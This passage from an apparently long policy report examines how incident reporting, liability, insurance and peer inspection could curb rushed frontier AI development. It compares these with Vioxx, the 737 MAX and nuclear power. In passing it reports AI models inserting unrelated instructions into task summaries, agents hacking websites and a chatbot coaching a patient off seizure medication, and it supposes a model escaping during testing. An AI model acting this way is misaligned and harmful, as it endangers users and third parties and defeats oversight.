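where $N$ is the number of tasks its agents carry out, $f$ is how often a task goes wrong and $d$ is the share of failures that the company notices. If reports triple in a year while the agents do twice as many tasks and the company notices one and a half times as large a share of failures, the agents are exactly as reliable as before. OpenAI found 27 task summaries into which one model had inserted unrelated instructions, and warned that its reports do not show how often such things happen. AI companies could help by publishing how many tasks their agents complete.

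An investigator also needs logs, which for an agent means its instructions, each command it ran and the reasoning it wrote down. AI companies already keep much of this. A regulator could copy Sentinel by sending every company the same search to run on its own records. The companies would return only the totals, which would protect users' privacy. Anthropic's quick review of its old test runs suggests that this is feasible. However, AI companies would be searching for evidence against themselves, whereas the insurers in Sentinel do not make the drugs they check, so someone else would have to repeat a sample of the searches.

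Finally, those who report incidents need protection from the consequences of reporting. If a company publishes a candid account of its model's misconduct, future plaintiffs can quote it, and SB 53 doesn't protect outside evaluators from retaliation. Murdick and Vogel suggest a safe harbour, meaning a promise that the government won't punish a company for what it reports. The promise would have to be narrow, as it is in aviation, or companies could escape punishment for an accident by reporting it.

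### How far these remedies would transfer

Confidential reporting by individual staff should transfer best to frontier AI. Each leading AI company employs thousands of people, so a government agency could publish what one of them saw without revealing who reported it. People will also report their own errors if the recipient can't punish them, as they do in aviation. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models and can't issue fines, could collect the reports.

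Sharing between companies will be harder. A report of hundreds of cooperating agents attacking a website could come from only a handful of companies, so removing the company's name would not hide much. The gain $g$ from a rival's failure is probably also large, because a customer put off by one company's break-in can switch to another within minutes. Only a disaster would frighten customers away from all of them, so companies have more reason to share lessons about catastrophes than about the smaller failures that might precede one. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. No agency runs the exchange, and outsiders cannot see what passes through it.

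An investigator would be useful even if companies did not cooperate, provided a statute let it demand records. Registering safety tests would also be cheap. A company would record in advance which tests a model must pass before release and what counts as failing, which would make it harder to leave out an unfavourable result, as Merck did with three heart attacks. Registration would work only for tests that a company can specify beforehand, and some of the most worrying behaviour in 2026 appeared where nobody was testing for it.

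## Liability, insurance and mutual inspection

A company can read an incident report and change nothing, without consequence. Lawsuits, insurance and inspection by rivals can each penalize it for rushing. A court makes the company pay after someone has been hurt, an insurer charges it every year for that risk, and inspectors from other firms can embarrass it before anyone is hurt.

### When the threat of a lawsuit deters

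A company deciding whether to test for another month counts only the harm that it expects to pay for, which is roughly

$$B = q\,\min(H, W)\,(1+r)^{-T},$$

where $H$ is the harm, $q$ is the chance that victims trace it to the product and win, $W$ is what the company is worth, $T$ is the number of years until it pays, and $r$ is the yearly rate at which it discounts later payments. The table uses hypothetical figures for a company worth $1 trillion with a discount rate of 10 per cent.

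| Harm | Size | Chance that victims win | Years until payment | Share the company expects to bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinctive accident | $1 billion | 90% | 2 | 74% |
| Slow, common illness | $10 billion | 20% | 8 | 9% |
| Catastrophe | $13 trillion | 90% | 2 | 6% |

The last figure, which no company could pay, is for a million deaths valued at about $13 million each, close to what American regulators will spend to prevent one death.

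In the earlier example of a close race, having to pay for all the damage to outsiders cut the share of unfixed defects from 60 to 30 per cent. A firm that expected to pay 74 per cent of the damage would leave 35 per cent of defects unfixed. If it expected to pay 9 per cent, it would leave 55 per cent unfixed, so the threat of a lawsuit would hardly change its behaviour.

Victims usually also have to show that the company was careless. American courts can find a company careless even if its rivals tested no longer than it did. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat for having no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo. The same reasoning could apply to an industry in which every company had shortened its tests. The paper adds that a voluntary safety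 standard can help a court decide what was reasonable.

### What Vioxx and the 737 MAX cost their makers

Merck's shares fell 27 per cent on the day it withdrew Vioxx, a loss of about $27 billion. In 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle some 27,000 lawsuits, although it had won most of the cases that reached a jury. It paid the US government $950 million in 2011 over its marketing of the drug, and shareholders $830 million in 2016. The three payments add up to less than three years of Vioxx sales at the 2003 level. The 2007 settlement comes to between $35,000 and $55,000 for each of the 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease that Graham estimated.

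Boeing's shares fell 11 per cent in the two trading days after the second MAX crash, cutting its market value by about $27 billion. In 2021 Boeing settled a criminal charge for $2.5 billion, of which $1.77 billion went to airlines, $500 million to the victims' families and $244 million to the government as a fine. It paid families more in private settlements. The regulators' grounding of the plane directly cost Boeing about $20 billion, far more than its settlement with prosecutors.

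Boeing's shares reached a record high on 1 March 2019, four months after the crash of Lion Air 610 and nine days before the second crash, so investors had not penalized the company for long. Share prices reflect both expected lawsuits and expected lost sales, so a large fall doesn't show that investors feared lawsuits.

The effect on Merck's conduct is hard to determine. In a 2008 agreement with 29 states, Merck promised to stop ghostwriting scientific articles, but Congress had strengthened the FDA a few months earlier, and that probably mattered more. Boeing corrected MCAS, accepted simulator training and set up a safety committee on its board. But in January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year agreement with prosecutors was due to end, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without four bolts. Prosecutors concluded that Boeing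 had broken the agreement, but they later dropped the case in return for another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending.

Little of this money came from the people who had made the decisions. Boeing's chief executive lost his job in December 2019 and left with about $62 million in pension and shares. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors over their oversight of safety, and the directors' insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement.

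### Lawsuits over chatbots

Plaintiffs suing over a chatbot have better evidence than Vioxx patients did, because the victim's account usually contains the whole conversation. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. They allege that GPT-4o gave her a schedule for stopping her seizure medicine in about 25 days. She died in February. The New York Times reviewed her chats and found that she had expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*.

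IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI's published rules for its models do not let users override the limit on reproducing copyrighted text, but give less authority to its guidance on medical advice. The family's lawyers say this proves that OpenAI knew how to set a firm limit. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the model was no longer available. No court has ruled on the claims.

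A transcript of a chatbot's replies doesn't show what would have happened without them. When the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued in 2025, OpenAI replied that his own misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Plaintiffs' lawyers now try to rule out other causes from the start. In a suit over the suicide of 15-year-old Mathias Habib, they stress that he had no history of mental illness and that the police found no family or emotional cause, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). Wan's case may be easier to prove, because a test after her death found very little of the medicine in her body.

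The companies have responded to these suits faster than Merck did. OpenAI announced parental controls within days of the Raine suit, and in November 2025 another chatbot company, Character.AI, barred under-18s from open-ended conversations. Regulators and senators were also pressing both companies at the time, so these changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

Lawsuits could also reveal whether competition shortened safety tests, because a court can order a company to hand over its internal records. The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI cut short GPT-4o's testing to launch ahead of Google. A settlement usually keeps such records private. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' suits in January 2026.

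### Bills that would make suing easier

Several bills would let more parties sue AI companies or would reduce what plaintiffs must prove. Like the stop-order bills, the federal ones will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first.

| Proposal | Who could be liable | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Senate, 2025) | Developers, and some businesses that deploy AI | A defective AI system causes harm |
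| AI Agent Accountability Act (Senate, 2026) | Developers and operators of AI agents | An agent hacks, and the company was at fault |
| CLAIM Act (House draft, 2026) | Developers | Third parties would find it easier to sue |
| New Jersey A5607 (2026) | Anyone who provides a chatbot | A user is injured, even if the provider took all reasonable care |

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, fits the break-ins of 2026 best. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Murphy said that executives could go to prison. That threat would reach the people who make the decisions, and would deter them even if their company were too poor to pay for the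 harm. However, a company that never measured its agents' hacking ability might claim it had no reason to know they could hack.

The New Jersey bill is the strictest, but it protects only users, so it would do nothing for a company such as Hugging Face. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reported in mid-November that the bill was still in committee. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act addresses outsiders, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). None of these bills would ensure that a company could pay for a catastrophe.

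### What insurers can add

Compulsory insurance can make a company pay in advance for harm it couldn't pay for afterwards. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. Without insurance, its expected loss is $10 million a year. An insurer covering the whole risk would have to charge at least $100 million a year. If longer testing halved the risk, the company would save $5 million a year without insurance and $50 million with it, provided the insurer noticed the testing and lowered the premium.

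Insurance also makes firms less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* argues that insurance reduces harm overall only where firms were already too careless and the insurer can monitor them. The argument is mostly theoretical, and its author, Cristian Trout, has a stake in the conclusion because he works for a company that sells AI insurance.

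The clearest evidence comes from Texas, where a rule made oil and gas drillers buy bonds to cover the damage they might leave behind. Judson Boomhower (2019) found that the rule drove out mainly small firms with poor environmental records, and that water pollution fell sharply. American car insurers have paid for a research institute that crash-tests cars and publishes the ratings.

Insurers have done worse in computer security. Some have underpriced the risk to win customers or accepted completed checklists in place of real precautions. After a break-in, they often send in lawyers first. The lawyers keep what investigators find confidential so that plaintiffs can't use it, which also prevents other firms from learning from the findings.

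Trout expects insurers to help most with rare, severe accidents that hurt people other than customers, because customers already punish unsafe products to some extent. One of his examples, which predates the attack on Hugging Face, is a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes. He recommends that the law require the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialised insurer that they own together. He would not let a developer use an insurer that it owned alone.

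The insurance market has been moving away from covering AI risks. In January 2026 the organisation that writes standard policy wording for American insurers introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Two months earlier, the Financial Times had reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer such exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them yet. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, which is less than a tenth of the Vioxx settlement.

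Nuclear power shows one way to insure against risks the market won't cover. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the industry's liability for an accident to the insurance available to it. Each American plant buys about $500 million of cover, and if damage exceeds that, every operator has to contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than ten times that amount. The cap would therefore leave most of the cost of a disaster on that scale to victims or taxpayers, but because operators share the bill, each has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants.

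### How nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept other reactors by the same maker shut while it studied the accident. That December nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

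Roughly every two years, an INPO team that includes engineers on loan from other operators spends a couple of weeks at each plant, watching staff work, and grades the plant from 1 to 5. INPO keeps its reports confidential, but it shows the grades to all the operators' chief executives at a yearly meeting, where a low grade is embarrassing. The operators' jointly owned insurer, which covers damage to their own plants, requires INPO membership and uses the grades in setting premiums.

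Embarrassment did not always work. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard history, describes how INPO pressed the owner of the Peach Bottom plant for years without success. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on shift. INPO then took its criticism of the managers to the company's board, and the chief executive and the president left in 1988.

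American nuclear plants improved greatly after 1979. A typical reactor shut itself down unexpectedly about seven times a year in 1980 and less than once a year by 2000. Plants produced about 56 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90 per cent in 2002. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement was due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules and operators gained experience. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that deregulation and mergers raised plants' output by about 10 per cent. Every American operator joined INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members. INPO and the NRC also both failed to notice that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which workers discovered in 2002.

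### The Frontier Model Forum compared with INPO

The nearest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

| Feature | INPO | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Every American nuclear operator | Six companies in 2025, without xAI or any Chinese developer |
| Inspection | A visit to each plant about every two years | None |
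| Ratings | Shown to rival chief executives | None |
| Penalty for poor practice | Higher premiums and pressure from peers | None |
| Sharing lessons | Routine reports of faults at each plant | A voluntary exchange of information on threats |
| Regulator behind it | Can close a plant | Cannot withdraw a model under American federal law |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027, according to a report by The Information that Stan (2026) relays in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The body would set standards for tests before release and for incident reports, and would certify outside auditors. The companies modelled it on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the business, and a federal agency supervises it. But nobody has yet said how the AI body would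 enforce its standards, and the companies dropped their original plan for federal oversight when a draft executive order stalled.

The six signatories of the White House accord have promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* points out that the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company for breaking a public promise. It also predicts that the audits will help courts tell negligence from an honest accident, which would make lawsuits a better deterrent.

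INPO had three advantages that a similar body for AI would lack. First, reactors changed slowly, so an inspector who returned after two years found the same one. There are fewer AI companies to inspect than there were nuclear plants, but their models would have changed by then. Second, nuclear operators faced little competition, because most held a regional monopoly and Chinese plants could not sell electricity in the United States. An AI company that admits inspectors from a rival risks exposing its secrets, and its customers can switch to a foreign model. Third, the NRC could close a plant when INPO's persuasion failed, as happened at Peach Bottom, whereas the bills that would allow stop orders for AI have not passed.

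### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a promise to develop products more slowly as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. A law on joint research gives only partial protection. It can reduce damages and keeps qualifying projects from being automatically ruled illegal, but it was not written for agreements to limit development.

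Suspicion of safety agreements between competitors has a basis in history. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete on pollution controls, and so delaying cleaner cars. They settled without admitting it. Safety is also a weak defence for such agreements. An engineers' society that banned competitive bidding argued that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings, and in 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let it defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

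Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI's parent company and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Dario Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Sam Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. Proving an agreement from public statements will be difficult, especially because the companies paused separately and kept launching models.

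Antitrust enforcers mostly think safety work needs no exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The Justice Department's antitrust chief invited the AI companies to bring him specific concerns. A 2014 government statement already reassures firms that share technical information about cyberattacks, but it doesn't settle whether AI companies may agree on how fast to develop their systems or when to release them.

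The law therefore seems to permit an AI version of INPO, as long as its inspectors keep commercial secrets from rivals and no member uses it to exclude competitors. It seems much less likely to permit an agreement among companies on a minimum testing period, which would do the most to slow the race. Companies can still ask Congress or a regulator to impose one on all of them, and antitrust law generally protects such requests.

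### How far these remedies would transfer

Liability will probably deter frontier AI companies from causing harm that a transcript or log can tie to one product, and the changes that followed the chatbot suits are modest evidence that it already does. It will deter much less when the harm is slow and common, and it can't make a company pay for damage that exceeds what the company is worth. Compulsory insurance could cover some of that shortfall, but no insurer has shown that it can judge how safe a frontier model is.

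Mutual inspection might work among a handful of companies that all fear the same disaster. Some evidence suggests that it improved nuclear plants, but their operators hardly competed and a regulator could shut down their plants. Without such a regulator, AI inspectors would have to rely on embarrassing companies into improving, which for years was not enough at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.
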